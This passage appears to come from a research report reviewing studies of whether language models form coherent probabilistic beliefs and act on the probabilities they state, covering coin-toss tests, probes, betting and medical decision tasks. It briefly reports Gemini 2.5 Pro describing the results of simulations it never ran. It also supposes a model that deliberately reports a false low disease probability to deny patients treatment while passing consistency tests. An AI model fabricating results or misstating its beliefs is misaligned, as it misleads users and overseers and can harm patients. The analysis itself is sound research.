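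Language models are natural candidates for this method because they make predictions without an explicit parameter. If their predictions had the martingale property, simulation could show whether a prediction of 0.5 for a coin flip reflects uncertainty about the coin's bias or confidence that the coin is fair.

### Language models that extend their own data

In an example from Falck and colleagues, a company running a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. It asks a language model to generate results for the other 50, and repeats this many times to decide whether to stop the trial early. The generated results contain no new evidence, so on average they should not change the prediction for the next real patient. If they do, the company's decision depends on how the model reacts to its own output.

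Researchers in 2024 tested the idea that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. They showed each model 50 outcomes from a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and had it generate 25 or 100 more, repeating this many times. One check compared the average of the early generated outcomes with the average of the late ones. Another tested whether the relation between two generated outcomes depended on how far apart they were. The researchers compared the results with the range that a Bayesian model with a uniform prior would produce.

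Most models stayed within that range over 25 generated outcomes, with GPT-4 the main exception, but left it more often over 100. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution instead of coin tosses, most models deviated clearly over 50 generated values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on patient records written as text.

Some of the failures over long sequences may be small errors that add up. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues kept the sequences short and discarded outliers for this reason. They also checked whether uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank at the right rate as the models saw more real data, which tests the size of the updates as well as their direction. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

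All these models are now old, and people rarely ask an assistant to continue a list of coin tosses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, instead had models answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single reply, which let them read the probability of each option directly at every step. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Kim and colleagues could reduce the drift either by pasting into the prompt a few answers that the model had given independently, or by fine-tuning the model so that its first predictions matched the ones it would make several answers later.

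Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing the drift does not by itself make a model calibrated. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when its answer came from the repeated sequence with no pasted answers. Five pasted answers restored the accuracy to 78% but raised the calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197, compared with 0.107 for asking once. Adding fine-tuning to the five pasted answers lowered the error to 0.067, but on another set of questions this combination had a higher error than fine-tuning with one pasted answer.

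They suggest that the model learns about its own uncertainty from its earlier answers, so the probabilities settle into a coherent belief. But the probabilities could also become stable because the model copies its earlier answers, which would not express any belief about the question. In a different task, Li and colleagues showed models a record of coin tosses and asked them to simulate sixteen more. Qwen3-8B repeated the first sixteen tosses of the record in 217 of 240 samples.

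### How much evidence a belief is worth

Since the martingale property leaves the size of updates open, measuring the weight of a belief needs a different test. Li and colleagues gave models some tosses of a coin, followed by sixteen new ones, and asked for a prediction. Let π be the share of heads in the old tosses and κ the share in the new ones. After 64 old tosses, a Bayesian with a uniform prior predicts

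(64π + 16κ + 1)/82

The old tosses affect this prediction four times as strongly as the new ones, and 4 × 16 = 64, so the old belief counts as much as 64 observations. For a language model, the researchers varied π and κ, fitted a similar equation to its predictions, and multiplied the ratio of the two coefficients by 16.

They tested nine open-weight models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters. Some prompts gave the 64 old tosses as a record, listing each outcome, and others gave a summary, such as 40 heads and 24 tails. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, so a Bayesian would count either as 64 observations. Without written reasoning, the record counted as between 20 and 53 observations across the models, and the summary as between 9 and 151. The table shows the results for five Qwen models on two questions, one asking for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses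 and the other for the probability that the next toss would be heads.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest, which had 8 to 12 billion parameters. The results also depended on how the question was worded. When the prompt stated the coin's probability of heads, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise its expected count after sixteen new tosses. Under the next-toss question, however, the stated probability had only as much weight as 54 observations.

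These differences can change decisions. Suppose 32 of the 64 tosses were heads, but only 4 of the next 16 are. The Bayesian's probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.45. With a weight of 20, the probability falls to 0.39, and with a weight of 151 it falls only to 0.48. A bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails is worth taking when the probability of heads is above 0.4, so an agent whose belief had a weight of 20 would stop betting too soon.

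The layout of the text also had a strong effect. When the sixteen new tosses appeared on a separate line, they moved Llama-3.1-8B's next-outcome probability with a slope of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for a Bayesian. The slope was 0.00 when the new tosses continued on the same line as the old record.

The probability a model gives the next outcome when continuing a list of tosses can also differ from the estimate it states when asked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-outcome probability followed the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, while the stated estimate followed it with a slope of 0.02. If the share of heads rose from 25% to 75%, the first would rise by 0.37 and the second by 0.01. When the prompt stated a rate instead of showing tosses, the stated estimate followed the rate almost exactly and the next-outcome probability did not respond to it. The gap was smaller in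 larger models. Qwen3.8-27B's stated estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.97, although the model could count the heads correctly only 7% of the time. The later section on whether models act on the probabilities they report covers the gap between estimates and choices.

Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no running count of evidence and work out each answer afresh from the text they are given. To test this, they added a vector to a model's internal activations that made it predict as if it had seen a record with more heads. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, this effect persisted through a neutral passage about a library, but at most 24% of it remained after sixteen new tosses, compared with more than 40% of the effect of a real record. This fits the proposal, since no text supported the altered prediction. But the effect lasted in Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different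 architecture, and nobody has yet traced the mechanism inside the models.

The result matters for assistants that compress a long conversation into a summary. The summary may preserve the model's current predictions but make them much easier or much harder to change. Because the error goes in both directions, no single correction would remove it.

### When the model writes out the calculation

Reasoning largely removed the problem. When Li and colleagues let three of the models reason before answering, the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the totals. Their answers gave the 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67, whether the observations came as a record or as a summary. If a model miscounted, it answered from the wrong count. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the record and the summary a weight near 64, while GPT-6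 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar improvement on harder problems. They built ProteinWorld, a set of invented laboratories with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives a prior over the classes, the probabilities of results for each class, and the results so far. The model must report a probability for each class and choose the next experiment. Because the researchers set the prior and the result probabilities, they could compute the exact posterior and compare the model's reported probabilities with it.

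Without reasoning, all five open models tested soon diverged from the exact posterior, which also led to worse experiments. By the end, they gave the true class a probability that was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than the one given by a Bayesian program choosing its own experiments. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the program's results throughout.

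In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula, and a solver had to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method to use, but it could not run code and reported the output of simulations it had never run. When the researchers gave it a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the Bayesian program.

ProteinWorld supplies every number that Bayes' rule needs, so success there shows that a model can recognise and carry out the calculation. Outside such problems, someone has to judge how probable each result would be under each hypothesis. Filbry and colleagues came closer to that situation with Twenty Questions, in which the models guessed an animal from yes-or-no answers. The game has no external posterior, so they computed one from the model's own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. Reasoning again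 helped, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions. But those judgements could still be wrong.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities obey the basic rules that de Finetti's betting argument supports. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. For almost every model and rule, answers to related questions asked in separate conversations broke the rule in more than half the scenarios. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of thirty. An agent that works across many conversations therefore needs to keep a written record of its probabilities, as Filbry and colleagues recommend. People can also inspect this record.

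### What a failure means for a single decision

A model that fails these tests is not an exact Bayesian reasoner about the data in question, but its present prediction can still be useful. A clinic deciding whether to screen one patient needs a probability for that patient and a loss, and calibration's guarantee covers only present forecasts. The incoherent predictor that gave 0.75 after two heads makes the same bets on the third toss as the Bayesian.

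For a bet on the fourth toss, the predictor's present probability is 0.75, but it gets 0.86 if it first simulates the third toss. A bet that requires a probability above 0.8 is bad by the first method and good by the second. Decisions to stop a trial early or pay for another test have the same problem, because they depend on predictions about later predictions.

An exact Bayesian can also make worse single decisions than a predictor that fails the test. Suppose nearly all the coins in a casino are fair, and one lands heads twice. A predictor that gives 0.52 to a third head is much closer to the truth than a Bayesian with a uniform prior, who gives 0.75, even if the predictor's probabilities would later drift in a way that no Bayesian's could. For a single bet, a record of how often similar forecasts came true is better evidence than a test of coherence.

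That record has to cover the same kind of output that the decision will use. Llama-3.1-8B's next-outcome probability and its stated estimate respond so differently to the same tosses that we would learn little about the calibration of one by checking the other.

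## Whether language models act on the probabilities they report

A language model can state that a patient has a 15% chance of kidney disease and, in another conversation, recommend for or against screening him. Its answers are coherent if the recommendation fits the stated probability, and the probability is accurate if it matches how often the disease occurs. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of models playing a game with hidden information, points out that a model can act consistently with badly miscalibrated probabilities, or state calibrated ones and act incoherently.

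With the earlier losses of 9 for a missed case and 1 for a needless test, screening is best when the probability of disease is above 10%, so it is best for a group of patients of whom 15% have the disease.

| Stated probability | Recommendation | Coherent | Accurate | Realised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Screen | Yes | Yes | 0.85 |
| 15% | Do not screen | No | Yes | 1.35 |
| 5% | Do not screen | Yes | No | 1.35 |
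| 5% | Screen | No | No | 0.85 |

The model in the last row states a probability that is too low and then makes a recommendation that goes against it, yet its patients do as well as those in the first row. Good recommendations alone therefore don't show that a model bases them on the probability it states.

### What would make a stated number a belief

Interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder start from this definition, as summarised by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman in 2025. On this view, 15% is the model's belief about the patient if it lets us predict what the model will do. The model should recommend screening when a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test, recommend against it when a missed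 case is only three times as bad, and accept a bet that wins 9 if the man is sick and loses 1 if he isn't. Savage's theory also starts from choices, but it requires them to satisfy his postulates exactly. Interpretationists accept a looser fit, so they can reasonably attribute beliefs to people, who also break the rules of probability.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. To learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely, an experimenter can offer a dollar if one happens or a dollar if the other does, and see which offer the person takes. A model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about money. But researchers can read every number inside a network, change any of them, and rerun the network from the same starting point.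 Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that affects what the model writes. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that learns to read some property from the network's activations.

They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

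To count as accurate, a probe must be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. In earlier work, a probe was right more than 80% of the time on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were added, its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had evidently found some property that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

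Coherence requires that the readings obey the rules of probability and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. Coherence alone is too weak, because sorting sentences by whether most Westerners believe them is also nearly consistent. Uniformity requires one method of reading to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported some evidence against uniformity in 2023, when they found that truth seemed to lie along different directions in a model's activations for positive and negative statements about cities.

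The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation in producing its output. Suppose an experimenter finds where a model represents the claim that umbrellas keep people dry and changes the representation from true to false. If the model then stops recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, that is evidence that its advice depended on the representation.

The accuracy criterion is the most open to dispute, since someone can hold a false belief and act on it consistently. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model trained on falsehoods could reasonably have false beliefs. They keep the criterion because truth is easier to check than reasonableness, and because true beliefs would help explain why the models succeed at so much. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue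 that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated probabilities are coherent without looking inside the model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 texts that each fit exactly one of three labels, and asked in separate requests whether a label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, the sum differed from 1 by 0.122 on average when the model wrote its probabilities out, and by 0.293 when the researchers used the probability that the next token was "yes". In 196 of 480 pairs, the next-token method put both the statement and its negation below one half. A program that flagged texts with a probability above one half would therefore often reach a different decision depending on whether its designer had put "not"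 in the question. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum differed from 1 by 0.064 on average.

### Testing a stated probability without knowing the loss

Yamin and colleagues turn the use criterion into two tests that need only a model's stated probabilities, its choices and the true outcomes. They don't assume any particular loss, because a model's choices may reflect preferences that nobody stated. They also don't require the model to choose the best action every time. Their agent chooses the probabilities q of its possible actions to maximise

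Σ_a q_a E_p[u(a, z)] − C(q)

where u is its utility and C is a penalty that can, for example, keep it from putting all the probability on one action. One choice of C makes better actions more likely but not certain. Another makes the agent balance utility against staying close to a default policy, which is the objective of reward training with a KL penalty.

The evidence about a patient enters this formula only through p. Patients with the same p get the same action probabilities, and any remaining randomness in the choice is unrelated to who is sick. So if the stated number is the p that the model acts on, the action should contain no further information about the disease once we know the number. Suppose a model states 15% for each of 200 patients and then diagnoses the disease in 100 of them. If 25 of those 100 are sick and only 5 of the others are, the stated numbers are perfectly calibrated,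 but the diagnoses contain information about who is sick that the numbers don't. Yamin and colleagues say that such a number is not a sufficient statistic, so we can call checking for this extra information the sufficiency test.

The monotonicity test checks whether, as its stated probability of disease rises, a model shifts towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is sick. Each action gets a score for how much more it is worth when the patient is sick. Diagnosing the disease might score 1, ruling it out 0 and deferring 0.4. Suppose that at low stated probabilities the model rules out the disease in 70% of cases and defers in 30%, for an average score of 0.12. At higher ones it diagnoses in 20%, rules out in 30% and defers in 50%, so the average rises to 0.40, as it should. The researchers don't know the true scores, so they divide the stated probabilities into five bands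 and search for scores that make the average rise from each band to the next. They report the smallest rise between neighbouring bands, using the scores that make this smallest rise as large as possible.

They ran both tests on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The models were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 at two settings, giving 16 combinations of model and task. Each model gave its probability and its decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other.

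All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers trained a program to predict the disease from the stated probability, then trained it again with the model's action as a second input. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks, along with the average result of the monotonicity test.

| Model | Fall in error from also knowing the action | Smallest rise between bands |
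|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

For the first three models, the stated probability contained most of what the choices revealed about the patient. Knowing the action reduced the error by 16% on average for heart disease but by only 2% for fever. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help, because recalibration changes every 15% into the same new number and so can't separate two patients to whom the model gave 15%.

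On the monotonicity test, nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear rise between every pair of bands whose choices differed. Six were compatible with no rise between some bands, and in the remaining one, Llama's choices about fever moved in the wrong direction. The two tests can give quite different results for the same model. On crying, Llama had the largest rise (0.266), but its choices also carried the most extra information about the outcome.

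A model can fail the sufficiency test without hiding anything. Suppose a model acts on a probability of 10% for half its patients and 30% for the other half, both figures are correct, and it diagnoses only the second group. Suppose also that when asked for the probability, it states the wrong one of the two numbers a fifth of the time. Then one in five of the patients with a stated 10% really has a risk of 30%, and the model's choices identify them. Any random variation in how a model states its probability will have this effect, so some of the failures may come from noise.

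Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities are coherent with each other. They checked the martingale property for a patient attribute, such as age group, that the prompt could include or omit. The models departed from it much more than a statistical program trained on the true frequencies did, and no model did best in every case. Models that did well on the tests of choice did not always do well on this one. A probability can therefore guide a model's choices about a patient even if it is inconsistent with the other probabilities the model would state.

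### What passing the tests would not show

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two tests together capture everything that stated beliefs and actions can reveal when the utility is unknown. If a model passes both, some agent of the kind they describe could truly believe the stated probabilities and produce exactly the same data. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute the model's report than to proving it true.

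A model can pass both tests even if every probability it reports is false. Suppose it halves each probability before reporting it. Patients with different probabilities still get different numbers, in the same order, so the reported numbers contain all the original information and the model's choices still rise with them. An observer who doesn't know the model's loss function would conclude only that it gives more weight to missed cases than it does, because different pairs of beliefs and losses can produce the same choices.

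In the more troubling example, a model could deliberately keep some patients from getting treatment by reporting a 4% probability of disease when its internal probability is 40%, then ruling out the disease in everyone to whom it gives 4%. Its choices depend only on the false number, so it passes again. These patients would turn out to be sick much more often than 4% of the time, so a calibration check would expose the error. But the check wouldn't show whether the model had lied or made an honest mistake. Distinguishing the two would require evidence from inside the model or from situations in which it had no reason to mislead.

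### One number behind sixteen answers

A researcher who specifies the loss can test more, since each loss implies a particular threshold. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player was the werewolf in a game where most players try to expose those with secret hostile roles, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would have the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked three questions about how likely the event was, to be answered with a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely", and 13 questions that called for a decision.

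Twelve of the decisions came in four matched sets of three. In one set, the first version had an instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. The second described a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless test, and the third was a bet that won 9 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 otherwise. The threshold formula gives 10% for all three, so a decision-maker who minimises expected loss should answer them the same way. The other sets had thresholds of 5%, 20% and one third.

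Smolin and Wilder treat the belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1 that each answer reflects with some noise. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assume

log odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log odds of z

with β_j positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They fit the constants on some cases and then test the model on others. On a new case, they infer z from some of the language model's answers and predict the rest. If the answers had nothing in common, no single number could predict them.

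For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Predictability roughly followed general ability, and weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers or more flexible curves did not improve the predictions. A single stated probability did nearly as well as the whole set of answers. For the best models, it supplied over 90% of the predictive power above chance, so if all the other answers together ranked 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability alone would rank at least 86% correctly.

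These results measure coherence, and they would be just as good for a model whose probabilities were all wrong in the same direction. They also allow each question its own threshold, so a model that screened only above 30% when told to screen above 10% would still be easy to predict. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a stricter analysis, which took each threshold from the instructions and allowed only a shift common to all of them. They fitted this on two versions of the decision and predicted the third, and did the same with three subject areas. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models and became much worse for the others.

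For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models Smolin and Wilder plotted, the fitted threshold was close to the one in the instructions, however the prompt presented the decision. Qwen3-32B followed the instructions less closely, and Gemma 3 4B less closely still. For weaker models, the threshold depended on the presentation, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a bettor who dislikes risk would also hesitate. They suggest that weaker models do have something like degrees of belief, because their answers rise and fall together, but that these degrees aren't probabilities. If such a model states 60% for one patient and 40% for another, we should take it to mean that the first case is more likely, but not use either number in an expected-loss calculation.

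Given the inferred z, the decisions of the most capable models contained little further information about the true state. Stated probabilities did worse on the same kind of test in the four medical tasks. The inferred z may have done better partly because it pools 16 answers, which averages out much of the noise in any one of them.

The researchers also tested whether a model's belief belongs to its weights, which are fixed after training, or to the reasoning it writes in a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers also predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning. An operator who wants to know the probability behind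 a particular decision should therefore ask in the same conversation, because a fresh one gives a related number but not necessarily the one that led to the decision.

### Small models that contradict their own numbers

Many organisations run small models on their own computers because of cost or privacy, and these models' choices match their reported probabilities much less well than larger models' choices do. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters on 200 cases from 20 public datasets. In one case, a student has passed no courses. Offering support to a student who would have stayed costs 100, and doing nothing for one who then drops out costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

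The researchers first asked for the probability five times, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence along with the stakes and asked for a probability and an action together. This separates the mistake of changing a probability because of the stakes from the mistake of choosing an action that doesn't follow from the probability just stated.

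The models made both mistakes. When they answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply, and the larger models did hardly better than the smaller ones. Mentioning costs also moved the stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 on this measure, after the researchers removed the effect of random variation between replies. A shift of that size would move a 5% chance of dropping out well above the 9% threshold. The evidence about the student was the same in both conversations, so it did not justify the change.

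Written reasoning helped some models a great deal. When asked to work through the calculation, Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen3.5 models made decisions that contradicted their reported probabilities only 5% to 8% of the time. The three smaller models still did so 15% to 50% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model to give its own original probability and the action that followed from it, never using the true outcome as a target. After this training, every model contradicted itself less often. On subjects absent from training, the error rate was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar subjects for five of the six models, and lower for the sixth. But when the costs were presented in a way unlike any in training, models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. Training on a related presentation reduced these errors, for example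 when a model was trained on insurance decisions and tested on decisions about paying for an intervention.

The stability of the probabilities showed the opposite pattern. The shift in probabilities from mentioning costs fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. New presentations added at most 0.02 to this shift, while new subjects doubled or tripled it. So the models' learned ability to apply costs depended on how the prompt described the costs, and their learned ability to keep probabilities steady depended on the subject.

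Fine-tuning with written reasoning produced the most coherent decisions on familiar presentations, with contradiction rates under 2% in the three stronger models. On entirely new types of presentation, however, Gemma 4 E4B and the two larger Qwen models did worse than they had with written reasoning before training. This suggests that they partly learned a template for particular kinds of problem rather than the general rule.

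Because the targets came from the model's own probabilities, this training makes the model's decisions more consistent with those probabilities but doesn't correct errors in them. If a model estimates a 2% chance of dropping out for students whose actual chance is 20%, fine-tuning teaches it to withhold support from them more reliably. In the medical tasks, the models' choices contained information about patients that their stated probabilities lacked, and training a model to follow its stated probabilities exactly would discard that information. A clinic should therefore check that a model's probabilities are well calibrated before training it to act on them.

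The same study tested whether models detect when a prompt lacks the information needed to decide. In half the prompts, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as how long the intervention takes to carry out. If either cost is missing there is no threshold, so the model should state a probability, name the missing cost and decline to choose. Answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After fine-tuning, the smallest Gemma did so in 85% and the others in at least 93%. But these models made more mistakes on complete problems than the models trained only to decide. For five of the six models, using both kinds in turn worked best. The first checked whether the problem was complete and passed complete ones to the second, which chose an action. The pair gave a fully correct response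 in 88% to 99% of cases.

### Beliefs inside a model trained on a Bayesian assistant

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model, which none of these experiments did. They used a task that Linlu Qiu and colleagues had designed, in which a user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The user weights each feature by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. An assistant recommends a flight before each choice and then sees which one the user picked, so it can gradually work out the weights.

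An ideal assistant can solve this exactly. It updates a distribution over the possible weights after each choice. For example, if the user passes over a direct flight for a cheaper one with two stops, weights that strongly favor few stops become less probable. The assistant then recommends the Bayes act, which here is the flight with the highest expected total.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same language model, one to reproduce the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other to predict the flight the user chose. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the two copies of Gemma 2 9B with the ideal assistant. The copy trained on the assistant matched its recommendations in 84% of cases, and the copy trained on the user's choices did so in 69%. The original model did little better than the one in three expected from guessing.

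Training on the correct answers worked less well than training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations. In early rounds, the user's choice depends on weights that nobody could infer yet, so the correct answer partly reflects chance, whereas the assistant recommends what the evidence so far supports. With unlimited data, a model trained on the correct answers would also learn the right probabilities, by the argument about log loss earlier in the report. The advantage of training on the assistant's recommendations is therefore probably that a model can learn more from each example.

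The 84% measures agreement with the ideal assistant, not with the user. The ideal assistant is sometimes wrong about what the user will choose, because a few choices don't fully reveal the user's weights. The two trained models also made different kinds of mistakes. When the copy trained on the assistant disagreed with it, that copy gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. For the copy trained on true answers, the figures were 48% and 26%, so its errors depended less on which flights were nearly as good.

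Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to read the ideal assistant's beliefs about the user's weights from the models' activations. The beliefs became readable at about layers 15 to 25 of 42 in both fine-tuned models, but the probes recovered them more accurately from the one trained on the ideal assistant. The probes recovered almost nothing from the original model. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so these results alone don't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion.

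The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs directly. They averaged its activations over the 500 cases in which the assistant was most confident that the user liked, say, long flights, then blended this average into the activations for a new user. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied it should and otherwise stayed the same. The copy trained on the assistant behaved correctly 77% of the time, while the copy trained on true answers scored 52%, about chance. Blending in a random pattern of the same size changed almost nothing, so the effect came from the content of the belief and not from the disturbance.

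Editing one layer at a single word had no effect. The edit worked only when it covered eight layers and dozens of words, so the belief seems to be spread through the network. In the top layers, probes could still read the belief but editing it there did nothing, which shows that probes can read information the model does not use.

Beliefs taken from the copy trained on the assistant raised the other copy's score from 52% to 61%, but not to 77%. The other copy's beliefs were therefore only part of its problem, and the rest was how it turned beliefs into recommendations. To measure that second part, the researchers fed each model's decoded beliefs into the exact expected-utility calculation. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant by only two points, to 86%, for the copy trained on the assistant. Agreement rose by nine points, to 78%, for the other copy, which means it held better information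 about the user than its recommendations showed.

The copy trained on the assistant therefore comes close to acting on the beliefs it has, and its remaining errors come mostly from those beliefs. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses its beliefs than a match between a stated number and a choice, since the experimenters caused the change. But the study covers one narrow task, and the uniformity criterion requires a representation that works across subjects. The study also provides little evidence about the probabilities a model would state if asked, because the probes bypass what the model writes.

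*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) also trains a language model on examples from a Bayesian teacher, but the model learns to write down its estimates before it chooses. When recommending films, it writes its estimate of how much the user cares about each feature, then the value of every candidate film under those estimates, and recommends the film with the highest value. A user can check that the recommendation matches the listed values, but can't tell from them whether the estimates fit the user's preferences.

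### Why some studies find a much larger gap

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and found that the models often acted against their own confidence.

In the main experiment, the models first gave their confidence in forecasting questions from the website Metaculus, such as whether an AI company would reach a certain revenue. They then received $100 to bet at the market's odds. If the market gives heads on a fair coin a probability of 0.25, a bettor who maximises expected money should stake all $100 on heads. A bettor with logarithmic utility, for whom each further dollar matters less, should stake a third of it, (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25). Most of the models did well on this coin example, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models got it exactly right.

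On the forecasting questions, each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been.

This gap depends partly on the design of the experiment, because the models saw the market price when they bet but not when they stated their confidence. The price is evidence too. A model that gives an event 80% and then learns that the market price implies 40% might sensibly lower its figure to 50%. It should then bet less, but still on the event. Learning the price can therefore explain small bets but not bets on the other side, which remain the strongest evidence of incoherence.

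In another experiment, the models could either answer a trivia question or call a search tool that always gave the right answer. Pal and colleagues checked only whether models searched more often when they were less confident, without assuming a particular threshold for searching. The models did, but the relation was at most moderate, and it was close to zero for two combinations of model and method. In the last experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were clearly the most consistent at defending confident answers and revising doubtful ones, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

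Pal and colleagues also found that, averaged over the experiments, a model's consistency had a rank correlation of 0.51 with its task performance but only 0.17 with its calibration. These figures are rough because they come from only seven models, but they agree with the other studies, in which more capable models are more coherent and calibration is separate from coherence.

Differences between the models explain some of the disagreement. Several of Pal and colleagues' models were small, and most date from 2024. The weak models in Smolin and Wilder's study also misapplied stated odds and were especially reluctant to bet, while their strongest model, from 2026, was mostly not reluctant. But strength can't fully explain the disagreement, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the strongest models in the earlier study and often failed its tests.

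The tasks also differ in how much evidence they give the model. In the kidney and werewolf cases, the prompt contained all the evidence and the model reasoned before answering, so it would tend to reach similar probabilities in two separate conversations. A question about a company's future revenue gives the model almost no evidence. Its probability may vary more from one conversation to the next, and its bet in the second conversation will often contradict the probability it reported in the first.

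The most important difference between studies is what they count as agreement between a model's choices and its stated probabilities. A study can test whether the choices track the probabilities, or whether each choice is the right one given the stated probability and payoffs. Suppose a model gives its answers to four questions confidences of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and declines to answer only the first, whatever the penalty for errors. Its choices track its confidence, because it answers the three questions it is most confident about. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining scores 0, it should answer only the last question, so it makes the wrong choice on two of the four.

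*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured how well a model's stated confidence separates the questions it answers from those it declines, and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. On a test of short factual questions, Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence scored 0.75 on the first measure and 0.55 on the second, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probability computed from the model's token probabilities scored 0.71 and 0.62, so it was somewhat better at predicting correctness. The model therefore tended to answer the questions on which it stated higher confidence, although that confidence was only a weak guide to whether its answers were right.

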